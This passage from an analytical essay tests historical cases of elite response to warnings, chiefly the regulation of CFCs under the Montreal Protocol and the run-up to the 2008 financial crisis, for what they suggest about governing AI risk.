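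The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a different kind of mistake. After the attacks of September 2001, senior American officials feared that Iraq might supply terrorists with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They took this extreme and uncertain danger seriously enough to start a major war. If we judged elites only by whether they respond to tail risk, the invasion would count as a success, even though Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of such weapons.

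A test of how wisely elites handle risk has to include whether they can distinguish real threats from false ones. This requires measuring how often they act when a threat is real and how often they act when it isn't. A government that responds to every warning, or ignores them all, would do perfectly on one of these measures without showing any judgement.

Judged by process, the suspicion of Iraq had some basis. Its government had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors, and intelligence agencies had underestimated its weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War. But inspectors returned in November 2002, and the United States invaded before they had finished, although officials could easily have reduced their uncertainty by waiting. Several of those officials had also wanted to remove the Iraqi government for years. If the episode starts in 2001, it looks like an overreaction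 to a shock. If it starts in the 1990s, it looks more like an existing plan that the shock gave officials an opportunity to carry out. Either way, a visible shock led to action, as the argument for hope predicts, but the action did not fit the danger.

Covid-19 appeared more than six years after MIRI published its list of features, so nobody could have chosen them to fit the pandemic. It matches several of them, since its timing was hard to predict, it called for global coordination and advance work, and leaders could catch it themselves. It was easier than AI in one important way, because doctors had long experience of pandemics. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that the world was not ready for a fast-moving respiratory pandemic.

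If the COVID-19 episode ends in the spring of 2020, it is a clear failure of preparation, made worse because the problem was easier than AI. Extending the episode to that December adds effective vaccines, which arrived less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The vaccines were a remarkable success of emergency response, but that kind of success helps with AI only if there is still time to respond after a bad start.

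Elites may also have been too cautious in the same episode. In challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that such trials could have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first one for Covid only after several vaccines had passed ordinary testing. AI Impacts' explanation is that regulators take the blame when something they approve goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. Ministers probably face a similar imbalance when preparing for pandemics, since few voters give them credit for one that never happens.

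### Larger samples

Three cases can test a standard of judgement, but they are too few to estimate how often elites meet it. The most extensive collection of ignored warnings is probably *Late lessons from early warnings*, which Harremoës, Gee and colleagues edited for the European Environment Agency in 2001. It contains 14 histories of hazards, including asbestos and collapsing fisheries, and draws 12 lessons. The editors asked contributors to judge officials by the spirit of the times and not with hindsight, which is a sensible guard against blaming people for what they couldn't have known.

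But the selection of cases determined the result. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 sequel, that all 14 cases had early warnings but no preventive action. The 2001 editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of works. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent), that the risk was absent. They checked each case against international scientific reviews where these existed, then national reviews, then journals. Only four qualified as false alarms. In about a third of the 88 the risk was real,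 and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest were mainly alarms that regulators had never acted on, or disputes about side effects and other harms.

One of the four was the swine flu programme of 1976. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a strain resembling the flu that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists believed that a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines, and about 40 million Americans got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

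The count treats this as a mistake, and judged by its outcome, it was. But the 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile whenever the chance of an epidemic was above about 2 percent, leaving aside the harm from the injections. The decision process was weaker than this calculation, because one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal, and according to the minutes the committee never really discussed the idea.

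A hostile commentary carried by Cambridge Network objects that the strict definition keeps the count low, and that Hansen and Tickner themselves decided where confidence was high. This is partly fair. If we exclude the cases with unsettled science, leaving four false alarms and roughly 29 real risks, false alarms rise from about one in 22 cases to one in eight. Neither figure is the share of all precautionary rules that prove needless, because the 88 cases are complaints about regulation, not a sample of regulations. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but the two groups come from separate searches, so comparing their sizes can't show which error is more common.

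Regulators also deserve credit for rejecting some alarms. When a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and larger studies found no link. A proper sample of past cases would include this decision as an example of good judgement.

Treaties provide a broader test of coordination. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled other researchers' measurements. Hoffman says in an account for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to be combined statistically. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, the analysis covered 53 treaties. The team had registered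 its design publicly, which makes it harder to pick studies to suit a conclusion.

Of treaties in six policy areas, only those on trade and finance consistently succeeded. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also did better.

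This is discouraging for AI, since an AI safety treaty would probably resemble security treaties more than trade treaties. One reason for the difference may be that each country gains directly from trade and so has an incentive to keep the agreement. If leaders came to believe that their countries would gain directly from AI safety too, trade treaties might be the better comparison.

The result of Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* is weaker than its title. They report that many treaties either have not worked or have not been rigorously studied, which are very different findings. Their sample also covers a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 existing treaties. A treaty that nearly every country joins is especially hard to evaluate because few non-members remain for comparison. The ozone treaty has this problem, so the method could easily miss a famous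 success.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials) and eleven plausible ones that it has not, including CFCs and human genetic engineering. An essay on Verfassungsblog also gives a long list of candidates, some with delays of decades or even centuries. These cases count against the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology, but they can't show how often people do, because nobody has listed the cases in which people gave in to the temptation.

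It is also uncertain how tempting the three cases were. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but the gains would be spread over the whole world. The group thinks the main reason to question its cases is that it is unclear who could capture the value. AI developers, by contrast, expect to keep much more of the value they create.

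Two samples can include the same case and explain it very differently, as they do with nuclear power. AI Impacts stresses public opposition and regulation, which it says raised the cost of building American plants tenfold. Hansen and Tickner blame economics more than fear. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. If cost was the main reason, utilities had much less temptation to resist. AI Impacts' essay also distinguishes restraint from wisdom, calling public support for current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken".

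Vermeer's RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these cases mainly because influential people already propose copying their governance for AI, but he also wanted cases that differed from one another. This approach is reasonable for comparing institutions, but it favours well-known cases.

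Vermeer reports a mixed result on nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever had them, though dozens could, and South Africa gave its weapons up. The danger of nuclear war remains. Vermeer defines a governance failure as a widely regretted outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. This definition excludes disasters that happen because nobody made any rules, which a forecaster worried about inaction on AI would want to count.

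### Why the base rates differ

| Sample | What got a case in | Rate it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Harremoës and colleagues | Officials had a warning and did not act | 14 failures in 14, by design |
| Hansen and Tickner | A critic alleged needless regulation | 4 confirmed false alarms in 88 allegations |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Researchers had measured a treaty's effects | Consistent success in 1 policy area of 6 |
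| AI Impacts | Somebody held back from a valuable technology | 3 cases of restraint in 3, by design |
| Vermeer | Influential people already cite it for AI | None; four varied histories |

A forecaster who took these rates at face value could put the chance of timely action on AI near 0% using the 2001 volume, or near 100% using AI Impacts. Both figures result from how the cases were selected. The treaty study is the only one of the five whose cases were selected without regard to outcome, so its rate deserves the most weight, but it measures whether treaties work, not whether elites heed warnings.

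The choice of reference class affects how much precedent there seems to be for restraining AI. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, which reports six case studies that took two to five hours each, argues that general-purpose technologies are a flawed comparison. Restraint has almost no precedent among technologies like electricity and the steam engine, but it has several among particular dangerous projects, some of which the report finds that protests helped to stop. Which class fits better depends on what people would be trying to restrain. Halting all work on AI would be like giving up electricity, while forbidding a few companies to train systems above a certain level of ability is closer to cancelling a particular kind of reactor.

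## Judging the ozone case: how CFCs were regulated

CFCs were a narrow group of products, so controlling them was more like cancelling one kind of reactor than giving up electricity. Sinick read only part of one book on the case, the journalist Sharon Roan's *Ozone Crisis* (1989), and MIRI drew no verdict from his reading. It remarked only that policy-makers may have solved a global risk "with surprising swiftness", and that people still debate whether they acted promptly enough.

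### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. American chemists developed CFCs around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foams and as solvents. By 1974 companies were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out in *Nature* that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. The molecules therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) destroys ozone (O₃) in a two-step cycle:

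- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years, so by the time a loss could be measured, decades more of it would be unavoidable.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said the hypothesis that they damaged the ozone layer was unproven. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it also promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. American consumers acted before their government did. They cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act on a reasonable expectation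 of harm, without waiting for proof, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from most aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. The European Community settled for a 30 percent cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity that still allowed its factories to increase output.

CFCs were easiest to replace in sprays, because other propellants and simple pumps cost less. Refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents had no such cheap alternative, and progress stopped there. The EPA proposed limiting the remaining uses in 1980 but shelved the idea after Ronald Reagan took office. The science also seemed to be getting less alarming, as the American National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. DuPont wound down its search for substitutes because few customers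 would pay more for them while CFCs stayed legal. By 1987, growth in other uses had brought output of the two main CFCs back to about its 1974 level.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which promised research and exchange of information but set no limits on production. Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) notes that the concrete obligations came later, in the Montreal Protocol.

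Two months after Vienna, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted such a loss, because the models left out the chemistry of the polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps very cold air over Antarctica each winter. Clouds form in that air, and the American agency NOAA (2026) explains that chlorine can destroy ozone after reacting with the cloud particles.

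On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of CFCs. They did so before anyone had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Negotiators had left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was in dispute. Two weeks after the signing, scientists who had flown research aircraft into the hole that August and September announced strong evidence that chlorine was causing it.

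Governments then tightened the treaty faster than they had negotiated it. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The first substitutes, HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though less, so governments regulated them too. The next, HFCs, do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to cut their use of HFCs by 80 percent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

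### How the treaty worked

The 1987 Montreal Protocol froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then required cuts of 20 percent from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could add it up at a few factories and ports without counting the gas in millions of refrigerators. The treaty also weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys and limited the weighted total, so a country could start with whichever uses were cheapest to give up.

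Two procedures made it easier to tighten the rules later. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of members can then require all of them to make deeper cuts in a chemical already on the list, without a new round of ratification. Adding a chemical to the list still requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

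Treaty members stopped buying CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, then stopped selling CFCs to them, and later refused some of their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. These trade restrictions removed the usual advantage of staying out, which is attracting factories that want to avoid the rules. They also made joining more attractive as membership grew, because a refrigerator maker outside the treaty would lose most of its export market once the United States, Europe and Japan refused its goods. Barrett gives the restrictions much of the credit for near-universal membership.

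Trade limits alone would have been harsh on countries that had barely begun to use refrigerators. Poorer countries got ten extra years to make each cut, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to use a Multilateral Fund to pay the added cost of switching from CFCs. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. An executive committee manages the fund, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, and UN agencies, the World Bank and individual governments carry out its projects.

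The fund is now under some strain. The treaty's technology and economics panel estimated that poorer countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. They had provided $965 million for the previous three years.

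### The CFC-11 violation

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, once the main gas for blowing foam, was disappearing from the air only about half as fast as before 2012. The slowdown implied about 13,000 tonnes a year of new emissions. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was making the gas illegally.

That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam manufacturers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 a second team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the violation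 began.

Scientists caught the cheating by measuring the air, without needing permission to enter a factory, and it stopped within about two years of exposure. That supports the optimists' case, but the cheating had gone on for at least five years before it was exposed. Ozone recovers slowly enough that a lapse of that length does limited damage. An AI treaty that took five years to detect a violation might well be useless, since a developer could train and copy many systems in that time.

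Scientists also never located the rest of the new emissions with the same confidence, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations nearby. Governments have known about this gap for years. At their 2026 meeting they discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also did not agree on measures against illegal trade. The air contains more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions can account for. Governments responded by encouraging members to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

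### Whether the response was prompt, and whether it worked

If the analyst counts from the warning in June 1974, regulation had stalled after ten years. One rich country and a few others had banned most CFC sprays, the EPA had shelved its next step, and world CFC output was recovering. After fifteen years, the treaty was in force and countries were about a year from agreeing to a complete phase-out. The verdict therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst chooses ten years or fifteen, and the case itself gives no reason to prefer either.

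The delay was also more dangerous than officials could have known. In 1984, when the forecast ozone loss had fallen to a few percent over a century, a hole was already opening over Antarctica every spring. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that if industry had built its refrigerants around bromine instead of chlorine, the world might have faced severe ozone loss everywhere in the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to understand it. Bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine does, and industry chose chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone.

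The outcome was nevertheless very good. In 2009, a NASA team simulated a world without controls and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared.

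The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of success. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong polar vortex produced more of the cold air in which ozone breaks down. NOAA scientists still expect recovery later this century, and estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine were still at its level in the year 2000.

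The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment's main report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. The Protocol exempts those raw materials because negotiators assumed that factories would consume nearly all of them. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that emissions from such uses have been larger than expected.

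Even this success does not show that elites would have managed without special efforts, which was MIRI's original question. Rowland and Molina campaigned publicly for a ban for years, which somewhat hurt Rowland's standing among fellow chemists. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs, and the settlement gave the agency a 1987 deadline. Companies then had to plan for American regulation instead of treating it as only a possibility. Outsiders seem to have made a real difference when officials had stopped acting.

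### Why governments succeeded

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed scientific warnings and diplomacy in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). On his account, scientists and officials built a case together, the United States pressed reluctant Europeans, and Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, kept the parties talking. Benedick was especially struck that governments acted before scientists had proved that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. If he is right about what mattered, a determined leading country could secure limits on AI while experts still disagree, provided that enough of the public is worried.

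The timing only partly supports him. Public alarm was high in the mid-1970s and produced national bans but no treaty. Skilled diplomacy was also available for climate change, which many of the same governments and the same UN agency began working on soon after Montreal, but the results were much weaker.

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson put more weight on expert assessment. In the early 1980s, different national bodies published different estimates, and each side could cite the one it liked. An international assessment led by NASA, which appeared in 1986, largely ended this by giving everyone a common account of what continued growth in CFCs would do. After 1987, the technology panel brought together engineers from companies that used CFCs, and they found they could replace the chemicals sooner than anyone had claimed. Electronics firms, for example, learned to clean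 circuit boards with water, or to stop cleaning them. Parson's explanation fits how the stall ended and how deadlines then moved earlier.

This explanation predicts that action on AI will wait for an assessment that rival governments and companies all accept, and will speed up if the companies' engineers help work out what is feasible. Climate change again shows a limit of the explanation, because emissions have kept rising even though the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published authoritative assessments since 1990. A shared account of the danger is therefore not enough when acting on it is expensive.

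Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and Sunstein start from that expense. Both use official American estimates, which made restraint on CFCs look like an extraordinary bargain for the United States. Sunstein sets them beside an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases:

| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
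|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same CFC cuts by the United States alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

The ozone figures come from the EPA and run to the year 2165, with most of the benefit coming from skin cancer deaths avoided. The conclusion would hold even if the estimated benefits were ten times too high. The second row is the most striking, because the United States would have gained about 65 times its costs even if no other country had joined. It therefore had a reason to act alone, as well as a further reason to bring in others, and hardly faced a coordination problem.

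This explains why the American government wanted a treaty, but it explains the timing less well. The balance of costs and benefits must have been nearly as favourable in 1981, when the EPA dropped its plans, but officials did not yet believe the benefits were real. Estimates of benefit come from scientists, so Barrett and Sunstein need something like Parson's assessment to explain the timing. The costs also fell, because companies began looking seriously for substitutes once they expected a ban.

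If the argument holds for AI, a country will accept limits when its leaders expect to gain more than they give up. A president who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in ten would accept limits that one who puts it at one in a million would refuse. The second row of the table has no obvious counterpart in AI. If safety depends on the least careful developer, a country that restrains only its own companies may gain very little.

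A more cynical explanation is that producers wanted the ban. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont expected to profit from it. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of the company's revenue at low margins, many firms could make them, and substitutes would sell for several times the price in a market with fewer competitors. DuPont announced its support for international limits in 1986, and two years later said it would stop making CFCs.

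Commercial interest probably explains why DuPont adapted so quickly after 1986, but it is a poor explanation of why the company faced limits in the first place. DuPont restarted its research on substitutes only after regulation began to look likely, and it feared American rules that would leave European rivals free. In 1986 it had no substitutes ready to sell for most uses, and it supported a limit on CFC growth, not a phase-out. On 4 March 1988, after three senators had reminded the company of its 1975 promise, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of over 100 scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont reversed its position nine days later.

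If producers' interests decide what gets regulated, AI companies can be expected to favour rules that burden competitors or open a market for something they already sell, and to resist limits on their main product. If the threat of regulation came before producers' support for it, as it seems to have with DuPont, then what companies say before they face such a threat is a poor guide to what they would accept once they do.

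### The contrast with climate change

Climate change is the closest thing to a repeat of the ozone case. Both involved invisible, long-lived gases and scientific warnings of harm decades ahead, and the same governments responded to both at nearly the same time. The 1992 climate convention set no binding cuts, the Kyoto Protocol set them only for richer countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 37 billion in 2024. Over much the same period, countries phased out more than 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

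MIRI set climate change aside partly because policy-makers would suffer little of the harm, and partly because the harm looked too small. In the median case, warming would cost the poorest people about 20 percent of their income each year, which MIRI considered far less serious than an AI catastrophe. Only the tail risk could therefore offer a useful comparison. But few qualified scientists expected even 95th-percentile warming to do more by 2100 than start to make some regions uninhabitable, and the IPCC saw virtually no chance of a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus.

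The judgement about extinction has held up, and expected warming has even fallen. In 2014 the IPCC projected 3.7 to 4.8 degrees by 2100 without further action, while in 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8 degrees under current policies. Scientists remain less sure about the most extreme outcomes, and Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers have studied these too little to dismiss them. Estimates of economic damage are also unsettled, and *Nature* retracted a prominent one in 2025, a year after publishing it.

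MIRI's point about who suffers from climate change looks weaker than it did. Heat killed more than 60,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2022, and fires destroyed whole neighbourhoods of Los Angeles, some of them very wealthy, in January 2025. But poor countries still face the worst effects, and a prime minister is in little personal danger from warming, so he or she still has much less incentive to act on it than a believer in AI risk would have to act on AI.

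Climate change is still worth including, mainly as a comparison with ozone. The comparison is hard to interpret because the cases differ in two ways. Giving up fossil fuels cost far more than giving up CFCs, and the people deciding had less to fear personally from climate change. Ozone loss increases the risk of skin cancer, which is most common among pale-skinned people, many of them in rich countries, and Reagan himself had growths removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987. A forecaster needs to know which difference mattered more, because AI may resemble ozone in personal risk and climate change in cost. Leaders who believe AI is dangerous have strong personal reasons to act, but giving up advanced AI would be expensive.

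HFCs help separate the effect of who is harmed from the effect of replacement cost. They warm the climate, so they harm the same people as carbon dioxide does, but they are fairly cheap to replace. Governments have treated them more like CFCs than like carbon dioxide. Almost all parties have met their first targets under the Kigali Amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The years when CFC regulation stalled also suggest that replacement cost matters. A CFC molecule from a refrigerator does the same damage as one from a spray can, yet governments banned the sprays, which were cheap to replace, and left the refrigerators alone. Cheap solar power has also done a good deal to slow emissions where treaties did little.

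One weakness of the HFC comparison is that governments regulated HFCs through a treaty that already had a fund, panels and thirty years of trust behind it, so those institutions may deserve part of the credit. But cost looks like the more important difference, which is bad news for AI regulation unless somebody finds a cheaper way to get most of what people want from AI.

### The score sheet for CFCs

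| Feature | CFCs | Easier or harder than AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the threat | Slow loss expected over decades; the Antarctic hole was a surprise | Somewhat easier |
| Earlier experience | None of global ozone loss, but plenty of regulating chemicals | Somewhat easier |
| Kind of coordination | Aggregate effort, and worthwhile for the United States alone | Easier, unless one careful AI project can protect everyone |
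| Work needed in advance | Cuts had to come decades before the full damage; most substitutes took under ten years | Probably easier |
| Personal incentives of elites | Moderate: some added risk of skin cancer, mostly later in life | Harder |
| Stakes | Serious worldwide harm to health and crops | Harder, since a smaller danger attracts less effort |
| Cost of giving the hazard up | About $21 billion for the United States | Much easier |
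| Substitutes | Immediate for sprays, within years for most other uses | Much easier |
| Number of producers | A few dozen companies | Similar for now; easier if others can copy AI systems |
| Visibility of harm | None until 1985, then dramatic | Easier after 1985 |
| Ease of verification | Good: scientists can check reports against the air, with gaps in some regions | Easier |
| **How elites performed** | Quick on sprays, idle from about 1980 to 1985, very good from 1987 | |
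| **Features that explain the result** | Low cost and available substitutes; assessment and outside pressure affected the timing | |

CFCs were the easier problem in most of the respects that influenced the result, so the eventual success is only weak evidence that elites will handle AI well. The pause in regulation deserves more weight than it usually gets. Officials had a credible warning, a modest cost and few producers to deal with, yet they stopped for about five years when the estimates began to look less frightening. The signing in 1987 is better evidence than the final outcome, because governments accepted a costly commitment while the cause of the only visible damage was still in dispute. The argument for hope depends on governments acting under that kind of uncertainty, although in this case the signatories could easily afford to.

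## Judging the 2008 financial crisis

American financial regulators had reports of reckless mortgage lending for years before 2008 but did very little about it until banks began to fail, whereas the ozone negotiators acted without waiting for proof.

### How bad mortgages became a banking crisis

House prices in twenty large American cities doubled on average between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. While prices rose, careless lending looked safe because a borrower who couldn't make the payments could sell the house for more than the debt, or take out a new loan against its higher value. Lenders therefore made more subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records), often without checking borrowers' incomes.

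Many lenders sold these loans to investment banks, which turned them into securities. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages, divided each pool into layers, called tranches, and sold investors the right to the payments. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the highest lost money only after the others had lost everything. Credit rating agencies therefore gave the highest tranche their top grade.

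Banks then pooled the lower tranches of many such securities into new ones, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies gave top grades to much of the CDOs too. In an invented example, each tranche in a CDO covers losses between 5 and 10 percent of its mortgage pool. The tranches lose nothing if every pool loses 4 percent, but if every pool loses 10 percent, they are all worthless, and so is the supposedly safe top layer of the CDO. The design protected investors against trouble in one region but hardly at all against a national fall in house prices.

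Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, turned these losses into bank failures. If a bank borrows $97 to buy $100 of assets, it has nothing left once the assets lose 3 percent of their value. The big investment banks had borrowed in about that proportion, and they had to renew much of the debt every night.

Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, spread the losses further. The insurer AIG had sold contracts that paid out if mortgage securities failed, without setting aside enough money for large claims. Other contracts let investors bet on mortgages they didn't own, so losses on the bets could exceed losses on the loans themselves. Firms traded these derivatives privately ("over the counter") rather than on an exchange, and outsiders could not see who owed what to whom.

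In June 2007 two hedge funds at the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and in March 2008 the bank needed a rescue. Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September, and the insurer AIG would have followed within days without government money. Lenders could not tell which banks were solvent, so they stopped lending to nearly all of them. Businesses that had nothing to do with mortgages also lost access to credit.

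Blinder, whose book Sinick relied on, blames seven things, which MIRI lists:

1. inflated prices for houses and some securities
2. too much borrowing throughout the economy
3. lax regulation
4. disgraceful lending practices
5. the unregulated securities and derivatives that banks built on bad mortgages
6. very poor work by the rating agencies
7. pay that rewarded reckless bets

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, blamed much the same things and concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Its main example was the failure of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to set prudent standards for mortgage lending, which only the Fed had the power to do. The Fed did not issue such rules until July 2008, after subprime lending had collapsed.

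Six of the ten commissioners, all Democratic appointees, signed that conclusion. Three of the four dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, pointed out that European countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and failing banks. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. The majority replied that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, contributed to the crisis but had followed other lenders into risky loans. This dispute matters less for judging elites, since officials did badly whether they failed to stop the risky lending or encouraged it.

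Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the crisis, raised a more important objection. According to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, he told the Commission that regulators could never have anticipated such a "perfect storm". That may be true of the whole sequence of events, but the Fed didn't need to anticipate it to require lenders to check borrowers' incomes, which is sensible even if house prices never fall.

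Canada is further evidence that the crisis was avoidable. Its regulators limited bank leverage, its lenders made few subprime loans, and none of its banks failed. Canada still had a recession because its largest trading partner did. If AI safety depends on the least careful developer, a country could regulate well and still suffer from another country's mistakes.

### Who gave warnings, and what happened to them

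In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small American agency chaired by Brooksley Born, asked the public whether its rules for over-the-counter derivatives still suited the market. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) proposed no new rules and invited evidence for both looser and tighter regulation. The agency had last reviewed the market in 1993. By 1997 the three main types of contract had a face value of about $28.7 trillion, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. The amount at risk was much smaller, perhaps $860 billion.

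The reaction was out of proportion to the release. On the day it appeared, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expressed "grave concerns" about it and questioned the agency's jurisdiction (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, *Joint Statement*, 1998). Officials had already discussed the issue at a tense meeting in April, which POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes from released documents. Lawrence Summers, then Rubin's deputy, told senators that the release worried everyone with an interest in the market (Summers, *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry*). InvestmentNews reported that Representative Jim Leach scolded Born and said that an agency created mainly to oversee farm commodities knew less about finance than the departments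 opposing it.

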